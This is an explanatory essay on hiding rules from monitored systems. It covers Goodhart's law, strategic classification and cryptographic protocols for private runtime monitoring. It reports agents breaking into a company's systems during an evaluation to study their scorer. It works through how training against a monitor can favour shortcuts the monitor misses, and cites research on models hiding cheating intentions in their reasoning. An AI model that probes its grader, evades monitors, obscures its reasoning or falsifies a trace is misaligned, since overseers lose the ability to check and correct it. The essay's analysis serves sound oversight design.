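In words, if someone drives nearly the same way as in the official test, the car must emit nearly the same amount. Suppose κ₁ is 15 km/h and κ₂ is 100 milligrams per kilometre. A car that emits 80 milligrams per kilometre on the official cycle may then emit at most 180 on any trip whose speed always stays within 15 km/h of that cycle. If it emits 800 on such a trip, it breaks the rule, even if nobody can find the code responsible. A regulator could publish this requirement and both numbers, because a car can no longer comply by recognising the official cycle and running cleanly only then, while polluting heavily on trips close to it. But the requirement doesn't cover trips that differ more from the cycle, and someone has to justify the choice of κ₁ and κ₂.

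### Goodhart's law in English hospitals

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". People judged by a number can improve it without improving what it stands for. The computer scientist Thomas Henzinger and colleagues, who devised a cryptographic way to hide a rule from the system it governs, cite English hospital targets as a reason to hide such rules.

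*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes these targets. In the early 2000s, the government required emergency departments to deal with patients within four hours and penalised hospitals that performed badly. Some hospitals left patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of treating them in time, because the clock started only when a patient came in. Some also brought in extra staff and cancelled planned operations while officials were measuring performance.

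These two responses call for different remedies. Unannounced measurement periods would have dealt with the use of temporary staff, much as unannounced tests deal with a car that behaves well only in the laboratory. Ambulances queued because the rule started the clock at the wrong event. The government could have fixed this by starting the clock when the ambulance arrived, and could have published the corrected rule without harm.

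Hiding the four-hour limit itself would have been worse, because hospitals could not have organised their work around it. Bevan and Hood report that the share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent in the spring of 2004. Gaming may account for some of the fall, and they criticise the government for not checking how much. But surveys found patients more satisfied, so some of the improvement was probably real. The hospital case is a much better argument for hiding when and how officials measure than for hiding the rule.

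### AI agents that investigated their scorer

Volkswagen's engineers designed their software to respond to a test, but AI agents may start investigating a test without anyone having planned it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the attack seemed to be motivated mainly by an interest in how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less by a desire to steal the answers.

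The finding is evidence that capable agents may try to understand the program that judges them, even if they have to leave their assigned task to do so. That knowledge can help them with every task the program scores, whereas a stolen answer helps with only one question. An operator should therefore not assume that a monitored agent will ignore its monitor.

The evidence is limited because it comes from one incident. The agents were also copies of closely related systems that communicated with each other, so the 700 participants are not 700 independent observations. METR had to infer the agents' motive from what they wrote and did, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its behaviour. A scorer in an evaluation also differs from a monitor in a deployed system. The scorer grades the agent's success, so an agent trained to succeed has an obvious reason to pay attention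 to it, whereas a monitor that only writes to the operator's log may have no effect on the agent's task.

The incident also doesn't settle whether operators should hide their rules. If the agents had been told exactly how the scorer worked, they would have had no reason to investigate it. Secrecy can give a capable agent more reason to investigate a checker, so an operator who relies on secrecy also needs to protect the place where the secret is stored.

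### A verdict used as a reward

An operator can also teach a model about its monitor by accident. If a company trains a model by reinforcement learning and penalises it whenever a monitor fires, the model's behaviour gradually adjusts to when the monitor fires, even though the model never sees the specification. The penalised learner in the water tank learned roughly where the shield's limit was in the same way.

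For a monitor with a perfect specification, this would be a good way to teach the rule. Real monitors miss things, and the model can learn those gaps too. Take a model that earns 1 point for finishing a task with a forbidden shortcut and an average of 0.6 points for honest work. Let λ be the penalty, d the detection rate for the shortcut and b the benign firing rate. The expected rewards are

shortcut: 1 − λd

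honest work: 0.6 − λb

Honest work is better for the model only if λ(d − b) is greater than 0.4. The table uses a penalty (λ) of 1 point and a benign firing rate (b) of 2 per cent.

| Behaviour | How often the monitor fires | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 2% | 0.58 |
| Shortcut that the monitor usually detects | 90% | 0.10 |
| Shortcut that the monitor usually misses | 30% | 0.70 |

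Training will discourage the obvious shortcut but encourage the less obvious one if the model ever tries it. The share of shortcuts that trigger the monitor then falls from 90 to 30 per cent. This could look like progress to the company because alarms have become rarer. In this example, a penalty of 1.5 points would make honest work the best choice again. But if the monitor fires no more often on some shortcut than on honest work, d − b is zero or less, and no penalty is large enough.

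This form of disclosure is especially powerful because a training run can supply many thousands of verdicts, and ten can be enough to identify the deletion rule's time limit. Unlike an error message in a conversation, the verdicts also have a lasting effect on the model's weights.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in an experiment at OpenAI. The researchers monitored a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer, for signs that it intended to cheat on programming tasks. When they penalised such signs strongly during training, the model learned to cheat without stating its intention, which damaged the evidence the monitor relied on.

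In September 2026, OpenAI reported that it hides its models' chains of thought from the automated graders that score their work during training. A grader that can't read the reasoning can't directly reward a model for making it look harmless, so a separate monitor has a better chance of finding reliable evidence there. The drawback is that OpenAI can't use the grader to discourage bad plans before they lead to bad actions.

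The separation is also incomplete. The same weights produce the reasoning and the final answer, so training on answers alone may still change how the model reasons. If developers keep changing the training until the monitor stops firing, they are also selecting models by its verdicts, even though no grader receives them. To keep a monitor independent, a company has to limit how often its results influence training.

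### The price of opacity

Hiding a rule can lead to worse decisions, although the diesel case makes a hidden check look safer. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* by Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) examines decisions about people who adapt to the rule used to judge them. A bank, for example, may approve loans by a score that applicants can raise without becoming more likely to repay. Applicants adapt to the bank's rule if it is published, and otherwise to what they believe it is.

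Let f be the bank's rule and g the rule that applicants believe it uses. Write err(f, g) for the share of applicants whom f judges wrongly after they have adapted to g. The price of opacity is

err(f, g) − err(f, f)

The second term is the error when everyone knows the rule. If the price is positive, hiding the rule causes more mistakes.

In an invented example, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and applicants would repay a loan if their natural score is at least 60. Raising a score takes effort, and applicants will add up to 10 points if they are sure this gets them the loan. The bank anticipates this and sets the limit at 70. If the limit is public, applicants with natural scores between 60 and 70 raise their scores to 70, so everyone with a natural score of at least 60 gets a loan. Applicants below 60 would need more than 10 points and don't try, so the bank makes no mistakes.

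| What applicants believe the limit to be | Natural score needed to get a loan | Reliable applicants refused, as a share of all applicants | Price of opacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 (the truth) | 60 | 0% | None |
| 65 | 70 | 10% | 10 percentage points |
| 75 | 65 | 5% | 5 percentage points |

In the second row, reliable applicants with natural scores between 60 and 70 stop at 65 or make no effort, so the bank refuses them. In the third row, those between 60 and 65 give up because they believe they can't reach the limit.

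Hiding the rule can also reduce the bank's errors. Suppose a regulation forces the bank to use a limit of 60. If the limit is public, unreliable applicants with natural scores from 50 to 60 raise their scores and get loans, so the bank misjudges 10 per cent of all applicants. If the limit is hidden and everyone wrongly believes it is 70, those applicants don't try to raise their scores, and the error falls to zero.

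A simple inequality helps to tell these cases apart. Let E be the group of applicants whose result changes when the bank hides its rule. For each of them, one of the two results is right and the other is wrong. If P(E) is the group's share of all applicants, then

price of opacity ≥ P(E) − 2 · err(f, f)

Secrecy therefore certainly raises the bank's error if it changes the result for a share of applicants more than twice as large as the open rule's error. Ghalme and colleagues prove a sufficient condition of this form. A bank that already has an accurate open rule has little to gain from secrecy and much to lose, since most changes will be for the worse. Ghalme and colleagues also ran experiments on real loan request data, with simulated applicants who had to infer the rule from other people's results, and found that hiding the rule could raise the bank's error considerably.

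On the file server, too, an agent that knows the 24-hour limit can request a new approval before it tries to delete a file. An agent that believes the limit is 48 hours will rely on a 30-hour-old approval, and the shield will block a deletion that a colleague would have approved again. The operator wants the agent to adapt by requesting new approvals, because each one is real evidence of permission. Volkswagen's adaptation, by contrast, improved the laboratory reading without making the air cleaner. Before hiding a rule, an operator should find out the easiest way to satisfy it and whether that would also achieve the rule's purpose.

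### Disclosing part of a rule

Later research considers options between full secrecy and full disclosure. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) assumes that people assign probabilities to the possible rules and that the decision-maker may release true but incomplete information about the rule. It shows that partial disclosure can make decisions more accurate, even though it also makes gaming easier.

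For example, suppose the bank has to use a limit of 66. Without any announcement, applicants think there is a 50 per cent chance that the limit is 50, a 30 per cent chance that it is 66 and a 20 per cent chance that it is 74. They will raise their scores by up to 3 points if doing so improves their chance of a loan by 30 percentage points, and by up to 6 points if it improves their chance by 60 percentage points.

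| What the bank announces | Probability that applicants assign to 66 | Natural score needed to get a loan | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 63 | Refuses reliable applicants from 60 to 63: 3% |
| "The limit is not 50" | 60% | 60 | None |
| "The limit is 66" | 100% | 56 | Accepts unreliable applicants from 56 to 60: 4% |

The partial announcement gives reliable applicants, but not unreliable ones, enough reason to make the effort. If the bank could choose its limit freely, a public limit of 70 would also avoid every mistake, and nobody would have to guess. The partial announcement also depends on the bank knowing what applicants believe. Cohen and colleagues find that even working out a person's best response to partial information can be computationally intractable in general, though it is manageable for some common kinds of rule.

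Real applicants hold different beliefs about hidden rules because they learn about them from different people. *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues, 2022) models groups that each infer the rule from their own peers' results. It shows that a rule chosen to do the most good overall can leave some groups worse off than before. In the bank's original example, with a hidden limit of 70, an applicant whose friends know the limit needs a natural score of 60, while an equally reliable applicant whose friends believe it is 65 needs 70.

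## A protocol that hides the specification from the monitored system

An organisation can easily hide a rule from the system it monitors by running the monitor on its own computer and having the system send its trace there. But the organisation can then read the whole trace, which is a problem if it is an outside auditor and the trace contains patient records or bank transfers. *Privacy-Preserving Runtime Verification* (Henzinger, Karimi and Thejaswini, 2025) describes a cryptographic protocol that hides the rule from the monitored party and reveals to the monitoring party only whether the trace breaks it. The paper's reason for hiding rules is Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

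*Privacy-Preserving Runtime Verification* (Karimi, 2026), a master's thesis based on the paper, keeps the method and measurements and adds details of the software. It also claims less than the paper, describing the cryptographic parts as standard and the contribution as their application to monitoring.

### Two parties and an ideal go-between

The protocol has two parties. The System is the monitored party and holds the trace. The Monitor is the party that holds the rule. Time runs in rounds, which might be a second long for a train and a day for a bank. In round r the System has an observation σ[r], a string of bits that describes what just happened. The Monitor's rule has a state μ[r], which summarizes the past, like the table of approvals for the deletion rule. Two functions define the rule:

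μ[r+1] = nextstate(σ[r], μ[r])

τ[r] = flag(σ[r], μ[r])

The first updates the state, and the second gives the verdict, which is 1 if the trace so far breaks the rule and 0 otherwise. The protocol covers only safety properties.

A stripped-down deletion rule, with one file and no time limit, shows how this works. The observation has two bits: a is 1 if someone approves the deletion, and d is 1 if the agent deletes the file. The state is a single bit m, which is 1 if an approval came in an earlier round. Then

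flag = d ∧ ¬m

next m = m ∨ a

Suppose both parties trusted the same go-between. Each round, the System would give the go-between the observation, and the go-between would tell the Monitor the verdict and keep the updated state to itself. With an open specification, both parties know the two functions, so the Monitor would give the go-between only the starting state. With a hidden specification, the Monitor would also give it the functions, which the System would never see.

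No such go-between exists, so the two parties must get the same result by exchanging messages. Henzinger and colleagues call their protocol secure if neither party learns more from the messages than it would have in the ideal arrangement. The formal test resembles the one for a simulatable auditor. A program given only one party's inputs and outputs must be able to write a fake transcript that no efficient program can distinguish from the real one.

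They assume that both parties are semi-honest, which means that each follows the protocol but may study every message it receives for extra information.

### One encrypted gate

Any rule of this kind can be written as a circuit of logic gates. The circuit can then be evaluated on secret data using a method called garbled circuits, which goes back to the computer scientist Andrew Yao in the 1980s. The method is easiest to understand with one AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. Suppose the System holds both input bits and the Monitor should learn only the output.

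The System makes up two long random strings, called labels, for each of the gate's three wires. L⁰ and L¹ stand for 0 and 1 on the left input, R⁰ and R¹ for 0 and 1 on the right input, and S⁰ and S¹ for 0 and 1 on the output. For each of the four pairs of a left and a right label, the System then encrypts an output label, using that pair as the key.

| Left bit | Right bit | Labels needed to decrypt | Label inside |
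|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | L⁰ and R⁰ | S⁰ |
| 0 | 1 | L⁰ and R¹ | S⁰ |
| 1 | 0 | L¹ and R⁰ | S⁰ |
| 1 | 1 | L¹ and R¹ | S¹ |

The System shuffles the four encrypted labels so that their order reveals nothing, then sends them to the Monitor. If the System's bits are 1 and 0, it also sends L¹ and R⁰. The Monitor uses these two labels to try to decrypt each of the four encrypted labels. Only one decrypts correctly, giving S⁰, and the Monitor can recognize it because every correct decryption ends in a fixed pattern. The System has also disclosed that S⁰ means 0, so the Monitor knows that the output is 0.

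The Monitor does not know the inputs, because L¹ and R⁰ look like random strings to it and three pairs of bits give the output 0. If the output had been 1, the Monitor would have known that both inputs were 1. No protocol can prevent this, because in that case the inputs follow from the output.

### Choosing a label in secret

Now suppose the right bit belongs to the Monitor. The Monitor needs the matching label, R⁰ or R¹, but can't request it without revealing its bit. The System can't send both labels either, because with L¹, R⁰ and R¹ the Monitor could open two of the ciphertexts and work out that the left bit is 1.

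Oblivious transfer solves this. The sender has two messages, the receiver gets the one it chooses, and the sender doesn't find out which. The software uses a version by Mihir Bellare and Silvio Micali, in which all calculations use remainders after division by a very large prime number. It relies on the fact that anyone can quickly compute gᵏ from a number g and an exponent k, but nobody knows a practical way to find k from g and gᵏ. The transfer takes three messages.

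1. The System sends a random number C.
2. The Monitor picks a secret exponent k and computes gᵏ and C/gᵏ. It uses gᵏ as the encryption key for the label it wants and C/gᵏ as the key for the other, and sends both.
3. The System checks that the product of the two keys is C, encrypts each label with its key and sends the results.

The Monitor can use k to decrypt the label it wants, but it can't decrypt the other label because it doesn't have the exponent that produces C/gᵏ. The System sees two random-looking numbers whose product is C and can't tell which one the Monitor made first.

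### A whole rule, round after round

For a circuit, the System makes two labels for every wire and encrypts every gate. The output label of one gate is then a key for the next, so the Monitor can work through the circuit one gate at a time. The stripped-down deletion rule needs five gates if they are all NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1.

| Gate | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
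| 1 | m and m | ¬m |
| 2 | d and ¬m | ¬(d ∧ ¬m) |
| 3 | the output of gate 2, twice | flag |
| 4 | a and a | ¬a |
| 5 | ¬m and ¬a | next m |

The System tells the Monitor what the two labels on the flag wire mean, but not those on any other wire. After gate 5, the Monitor therefore has a label for the new state but does not know whether it means "approved" or "not approved".

In the next round, the System makes new labels for the other wires but reuses the same two labels for the state, so the Monitor already has the one it needs. The protocol therefore needs oblivious transfer only at the start, when the Monitor enters its starting state. Each later round takes a single message from the System. If the agent gets an approval in round 1 and deletes the file in round 3, the Monitor reads 0, 0, 0, just as it would if nothing had happened.

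Sending a single message is convenient but does little to reduce communication. Karimi notes that the message can be tens of megabytes, so the number of messages is fairly unimportant.

### Hiding the wiring

In the method so far, the System needs the circuit because it gives each wire the same labels at both ends. Keeping the rule secret hides from the System which output connects to which input. Henzinger and colleagues solve this by adapting a technique from Yi Liu, Qi Wang and Siu-Ming Yiu, whose protocol can't carry a secret state from one round to the next. Every gate is a NAND gate, so gate types reveal nothing and only the wiring has to be hidden.

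1. During setup, the Monitor picks a random number g for every wire that starts at a circuit input or a gate and leads to another gate. For each gate input that the wire leads to, it also picks a secret exponent t and computes gᵗ. It sends the System a list of the g's and a list of the gᵗ's. For the five-gate rule, the lists have six and ten entries.
2. In each round, the System uses two secret exponents, one for the bit 0 and one for the bit 1. It raises every number in both lists to each exponent, and the results are the labels.
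3. The System encrypts the gates with these labels and sends them, as before.
4. When the Monitor opens a gate, it gets a label of the form gᵃ. The gate at the other end of the wire needs the label (gᵗ)ᵃ, so the Monitor raises what it has to the power t.

Step 4 works because the order of two exponents doesn't matter:

(gᵗ)ᵃ = (gᵃ)ᵗ

For example, take the prime 23, with g = 3, t = 2 and a = 5. The Monitor's list contains 3² = 9, and the System computes 9⁵, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 23. The Monitor opens a gate and finds 3⁵, which leaves 13, and 13² also leaves 8. The two ends of the wire therefore match, without revealing to the System that they belong together. To carry the state forward, the System reuses the exponents of one round's state outputs as the main exponents of the next round.

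Henzinger and colleagues base the secrecy of the wiring on the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, which is that someone who sees gᵃ and gᵇ, but knows neither exponent, cannot efficiently distinguish gᵃᵇ from a random power of g. The protocol seems not to need this assumption to hide the wiring. In the example with 23, the protocol would use a set of 11 numbers, and the powers of 3 and the powers of 4 each include all 11, so a 9 in the second list is equally likely to come from 3 or 4. Since the Monitor uses a new random exponent for every gate input, the lists would hide the wiring even from a System with unlimited computing power.

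The protocol needs the assumption to protect the System's data. Suppose that two wires have the numbers g and gᵇ, and that the Monitor finds the label gᵃ on the first. The label on the second is gᵃᵇ if both wires carry the same bit, and some other power of g if they don't. A Monitor that could distinguish the two cases could compare all the wires and reconstruct the System's data. Under the assumption, a Monitor that doesn't know b can't distinguish them.

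The published software appears to break this condition. According to Karimi, it produces random group elements by raising 4 to random exponents. A Monitor that kept those exponents could calculate b for any two wires. A semi-honest party may examine its own random choices, so the protocol is meant to withstand this kind of attack. Generating the elements another way, such as by squaring random numbers, would remove the weakness. Karimi also notes that the exponents come from a generator that is not cryptographically secure, and marks it for replacement. The software is suitable for measuring speed, but not for protecting a real rule or real data.

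### How long one event takes

Henzinger and colleagues tested two main examples. In the first, an office building counts how many type A and type B employees enter and leave through each door. The building must never contain fewer type A employees than type B employees. In the second, a program with many parts uses locks to control access to shared resources, and nothing may lock or unlock the same lock twice in a row. The Monitor's state consists of two counters for the building and one bit per lock for the program.

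They ran both parties on one personal computer with an Intel Core i5-1235U processor and 16 gigabytes of memory. The main setting is the length of the prime, because longer primes are harder to attack but slow down the calculations. The table gives times for 1,024-bit primes. It includes three smaller rules from earlier work by Ryotaro Banno and colleagues, two of them about blood glucose in people with diabetes. Banno and colleagues check encrypted data with a state machine, and the last column gives their time for the faster of two methods.

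| Rule | Gates | Hidden-specification protocol, per event | Banno and colleagues, per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood glucose, formula ψ₄ | 89 | 0.23 s | 0.049 s |
| Blood glucose, formula ψ₂ | 118 | 0.24 s | 0.182 s |
| Counting ones in the input, modulo 500 | 146 | 0.30 s | about 0.002 s |
| 300 locks | 5,700 | 19.96 s | 10⁶ years (estimate) |
| Building with ten doors | 7,127 | 18.94 s | 10 hours (estimate) |

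Banno and colleagues' method is faster on all three of their own rules, though they used a more powerful computer. Their method slows down as the number of states grows. Of the two larger rules, the building rule needs at least 2³² states and the lock rule at least 2³⁰⁰, because each of the 300 locks can be locked or unlocked independently. A circuit needs only a few more gates for each additional lock.

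Henzinger and colleagues calculated both estimates by assuming that the time grows in proportion to the number of states. This gives about ten hours for the building, as published, but more than 10⁷⁷ years for the locks. The published figure of a million years for the locks must therefore be a mistake, though the method would be impractical either way. Karimi repeats the estimate, but describes the time in one chapter as proportional to the number of states and in another as proportional to the square of that number.

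The comparison also covers only speed, because the two methods protect different things. In Banno and colleagues' method, the party that does the checking knows the rule but doesn't see the data. Only the System learns whether it complied, so an auditor could not use this method.

Hiding the rule makes monitoring much slower. With an open specification, the largest building rule, with 30 doors and 42,145 gates, took under a minute per event, even with a 4,096-bit setting. With a hidden specification, a single event could take over 30 minutes at the highest settings. Most of that time goes into the System's calculations, because it has to compute powers of very large numbers for every wire, whereas the open version needs only random strings.

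If the rule is small, a large amount of System data adds little to the time. When Henzinger and colleagues added hundreds of internal doors that the rule ignored, the time per event rose only slightly, though the messages grew more noticeably. This matters for secrecy because a System has to enter all its data when the protocol hides which data the rule uses.

Henzinger and colleagues treat 1,024 bits as the bottom of the industrial range, but current practice generally requires at least 2,048. At twice the length, computing each power takes about six to eight times as much work, so the building rule would take roughly two minutes per event instead of 19 seconds.

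### Agent actions that could wait

An AI agent can afford to wait a quarter of a second before almost any tool call. A delay of 19 seconds is acceptable for an action that is rare, consequential and hard to undo, such as

- paying a new supplier
- deleting a backup
- releasing new software to customers
- changing who has access to an account
- sending an email to someone outside the company

The same delay would be too long for reading a file, searching a database during a conversation or clicking through a website. An agent that made 50 tool calls for one task would wait almost 16 minutes in total. By comparison, Agent-C's check added about two and a half minutes to an average task with the largest Qwen3 model.

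The operator could use the protocol only for the risky calls, but this would reveal to the System that the rule is about those calls. The operator could also let every action go ahead and send the message afterwards, but the protocol could then no longer prevent violations.

A better solution may be to prepare the encrypted gates in advance. The gates depend on the random exponents and not on what the agent does, so the System could prepare the next few rounds while the agent is idle. When an event occurs, the System only has to pick the labels that match it and send them with the gates. The agent would then wait for the transmission and the Monitor's share of the work, which is the smaller one. This doesn't help an agent that acts continuously, because the total computation stays the same.

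Sending messages also takes time, which the measurements left out because both parties ran on the same computer. Based on the format Karimi describes, a round of the ten-door rule comes to about 10 megabytes, which takes just under a second to send at 100 megabits per second. An agent with 200 events a day would send about two gigabytes each day.

The size of the circuit also limits which rules are practical. For 300 files, the stripped-down deletion rule would need about 2,400 gates, with five for each file and three to combine each flag after the first. At the rates in the table, each event would take 5 to 8 seconds. The original 24-hour limit would require a counter for every file, and the number of files would have to be fixed in advance because a circuit can't grow as MonPoly's table does. A classifier with millions of learned numbers would need a circuit far too large to be practical.

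### What each party still learns

The System learns the number of gates, because it has to encrypt each one. It also learns the number of bits in the Monitor's state, because each bit requires one oblivious transfer. These numbers can reveal something about the rule. For example, a System with 300 locks that sees a 300-bit state can guess that the rule tracks every lock. The Monitor could add unused gates and state bits up to a standard size, but they would add work to every round.

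The Monitor may also answer each message with "proceed" or "terminate". These answers are verdicts, so the general limit on how many rules a series of verdicts can distinguish applies to them. A run that ends at the first "terminate" reveals less than one that continues, because T rounds have only T + 1 possible outcomes instead of 2ᵀ. Karimi says in one place that the System never receives the verdict, but the thesis's security proofs and software both send the System the answer in every round. Henzinger and colleagues make the reply optional. Without it, the System gets no information about the boundary, but the Monitor can't stop anything.

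Hiding the specification from the System weakens the protection of the System's data. The Monitor learns one bit per round, and the System can't check what that bit represents. The Monitor might have entered a circuit that has nothing to do with compliance, such as one that stores a 32-bit account number in its state and outputs one bit of it in each of the next 32 rounds. The definition of security permits this, because the trusted go-between would also have evaluated any circuit the Monitor handed over.

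A second auditor could fix this. If the Monitor showed the auditor its rule and secret exponents, the auditor could recompute the two lists and compare them with the ones the System received. The lists don't change between rounds, so one check would cover the wiring for the whole run, but the auditor would then know the rule too.

### A dishonest System

The protocol does not check whether the reported trace is true. If the agent deletes a file and the System enters the bits for "nothing happened", the Monitor correctly calculates that nothing broke the rule. The System also prepares the encrypted gates, so it could falsify the verdict by preparing them incorrectly. The security proofs assume semi-honest parties, which excludes both kinds of cheating.

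Stronger protocols can force a party to compute correctly, but they would not solve the first problem, since the party can still enter false data. Henzinger and colleagues suggest a less demanding compromise that catches a cheating party with some probability in each round. They argue that repeated rounds make detection almost certain. If the probability is 10 per cent, a System that cheats 50 times is caught in more than 99 per cent of cases. However, a System that cheats only once, at the moment when it matters, still has a 90 per cent chance of escaping detection.

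For an AI agent, "the System" could be the language model or the organisation that runs it, and the two deserve different amounts of trust.

| Who runs the System's side | Who runs the Monitor | Who doesn't know the rule | Who could falsify the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's software, which the model can't change | An outside auditor | The operator and the model | The operator |
| Software that the model can change | An outside auditor | The operator and the model | The operator or the model |
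| The operator's software, which sends an ordinary readable trace | The operator itself | The model | The operator, which would only deceive itself |

The protocol best suits the first arrangement. Karimi argues that a regulator and a service provider both have institutional reasons to follow a protocol, even if they are curious about each other's data. A company that signs its reports can lose its licence for falsifying them. These incentives don't apply to a model. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation did not behave like semi-honest parties, so the software that records an agent's tool calls and runs the protocol has to be somewhere the agent can't reach.

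The protocol is unnecessary in the third arrangement, where an operator wants to hide a rule from its own model. The operator is already allowed to read the trace, so it can run MonPoly on a separate computer and leave the rule out of the model's instructions. This hides the rule just as well and takes milliseconds instead of seconds.

### A key or an obscured mechanism

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published a list of requirements for military ciphers. One of them, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher must stay secure even if the enemy gets hold of everything except the key. An army can replace a stolen key in minutes, but replacing a cipher machine takes years. A public mechanism also gets more scrutiny, so people find its faults earlier.

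The protocol follows the principle because its mathematics and code are public, and it depends only on random numbers that the parties can replace at any time. The rule it hides, however, may be an example of "security through obscurity", where a system is safe only as long as nobody knows how it works. The table compares the 24-hour deletion limit with a random choice of test conditions, like the unannounced tests for cars.

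| What makes a good key | The 24-hour limit | A random choice of tests |
|---|---|---|
| It is random and comes from a very large set | No: 24 is one of the first numbers that anyone would guess | Yes, if there are enough possible conditions |
| Using it doesn't disclose it | Every visible verdict discloses something | The test discloses it, but by then it is out of date |
| The owner can replace it freely | Only with another limit that still makes sense | Yes, before every test |

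By these criteria, the 24-hour limit is a poor key. The operator chose it because older approvals are less reliable, and a random number of hours would not serve that purpose. The choice of tests is much closer to a real key.

The open-specification protocol allows a compromise, because it hides the Monitor's starting state as well as the System's data, and that state can contain a number. An operator could publish the circuit for "the approval must be less than h hours old" and enter h as part of the secret state, which each round would copy unchanged into the next. Everyone could then examine the form of the rule and debate whether it is fair, while the limit stayed secret. If the limit leaked, the operator could choose another and repeat the setup. The open-specification protocol is also much faster than the one that hides the specification.

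Hidden wiring is necessary only if the kind of rule is itself secret, for example if a bank must not learn which pattern of transfers a regulator looks for. Such a rule is a mechanism in Kerckhoffs's sense. If it leaks, the regulator has to invent a new way of detecting the same crime, which encryption can't provide.

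## Monitoring a trace that the monitor cannot read

Every field an operator adds to a trace lets a monitor check more rules but also gives more private data to whoever runs the monitor. A rule about known payees needs account numbers, and a rule about consent may need users' messages. Monitoring systems other than AI raises the same problem. A glucose sensor records a patient's health, a car's positions reveal where its driver lives, and a drone's speed and battery level can reveal its owner's business plans.

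The hidden-specification protocol hides the trace from the Monitor, but it took about 19 seconds per event for the larger rules. Researchers have also monitored private traces by computing on encrypted data, calculating a score inside a garbled circuit, and splitting the trace among several monitors. These methods differ in speed and in who receives the result, which affects who can learn the boundary.

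### Running a rule on encrypted readings

Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. A client encrypts its data and sends it to a server, which returns an encrypted result that only the client can decrypt. *Oblivious Online Monitoring for Safety LTL Specification via Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Banno, Matsuoka and colleagues, 2022) uses this to check safety properties as the data arrives.

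The server first turns the rule into a finite-state machine. It knows every state and transition, because the machine is not encrypted. But it doesn't know which state the machine is in, because each transition depends on an encrypted reading.

The basic operation is a selector. It takes an encrypted bit and two encrypted values, and produces an encrypted copy of the first value if the bit is 1 and of the second if the bit is 0. The server does this without learning which value it selected.

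Suppose a rule forbids two high glucose readings in a row, and the patient's device sends one encrypted bit per reading, 1 for high and 0 for normal. The server can keep two encrypted answers:

- A: has the trace broken the rule?
- B: would the trace break the rule if the next reading were high?

After a high reading, the new A is the old B, and the new B is "yes". After a normal reading, both new answers are the old A. The table shows what the answers would be if someone decrypted them.

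| Reading | A: broken now? | B: broken if the next reading is high? |
|---|---|---|
| Start | No | No |
| High | No | Yes |
| Normal | No | No |
| High | No | Yes |
| High | Yes | Yes |

The server makes the same two selections every time, and all the answers look like random data to it. After each reading, it sends A to the patient's device, which decrypts the verdict.

This is a small case of an algorithm called Reverse. An earlier method worked from the last reading to the first, because the server has the set of final states that mean a violation in advance, so it does not work on a trace that is still growing. Reverse therefore builds a second machine that gives the same verdicts when it reads the trace backwards, and keeps one encrypted answer for each of that machine's states. In the example, the backward machine is the same as the forward one, but for other rules it can be exponentially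 larger.

The other algorithm, Block, keeps the forward machine and stores its current state as an encrypted number. For each block of bits, such as the nine bits that encode a glucose reading, the server works out where the block would lead from each possible state. It then uses the encrypted current state to select the right result, but must first convert that state into a form that can control a selector. This conversion takes nearly a thousand times as long as one selection.

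Both algorithms must also limit noise, the small random errors that make the encryption secure. Each operation adds noise, and too much would make the result unreadable even to the client. The server therefore periodically runs a slow step called bootstrapping, which reduces the noise.

### Glucose readings from simulated patients

Banno and colleagues tested six rules on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, with one reading per minute for 12 hours or seven days. The table gives the average time a workstation took per reading for three of the rules.

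| Rule | States forwards | States backwards | Reverse | Block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay between 70 and 180 | 21 | 20 | 0.002 s | 0.17 s |
| Recover from a very low reading within 25 minutes | 237 | 237 | 0.004 s | 0.21 s |
| Stay at 70 or above from minute 100 to minute 700 | 10,524 | 2,712,974 | 22 s | 0.18 s |

Reverse is much faster than Block for small machines but much slower when the backward machine is large. For another rule, the workstation ran out of memory while building the backward machine. Block's time hardly changed, because only 1 to 27 states were reachable at any moment in these tests. Even 22 seconds is fast enough when readings arrive once a minute.

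Encrypting a reading took 0.04 seconds on a small computer with an encryption accelerator and 1.5 seconds on one without, so a cheap wearable device could probably do the client's share of the work.

The estimate of a million years for 300 locks assumes one large machine for all of them. But the rule treats each lock separately, so a server could run 300 tiny machines and combine their encrypted verdicts with "or", which should take seconds. The deletion rule can be split by file in the same way. With approval ages in whole hours, ten machines of about 25 states each could replace a single machine of about 10¹⁴ states for ten files. The building rule doesn't split this way because it compares totals over all the doors.

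### A verdict that only the client receives

The server can read neither the data nor the verdict, so the method suits a company that sells a warning service to patients. It doesn't suit an operator who wants to block an agent's actions, because the server would need to read the verdict to block them.

Since the server receives no output, it can't extract the client's data bit by bit, as a dishonest Monitor could in the hidden-specification protocol. It could still return a wrong verdict that the client couldn't detect. Banno and colleagues assume that the server follows the protocol and leave a dishonest server to future work.

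They do allow for a dishonest client that tries to learn the rule. The noise in a returned verdict could carry information about the server's calculations, so the server randomizes the verdict before sending it. The client can still learn something about the rule's boundary by comparing its own readings with the verdicts on them. Banno and colleagues point out that no finite number of verdicts can identify a machine if the client has no other information about it. But clients often know roughly what a rule is about, and nine verdicts could then be enough to find the upper limit a rule sets on a nine-bit reading.

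### Arithmetic on encrypted values

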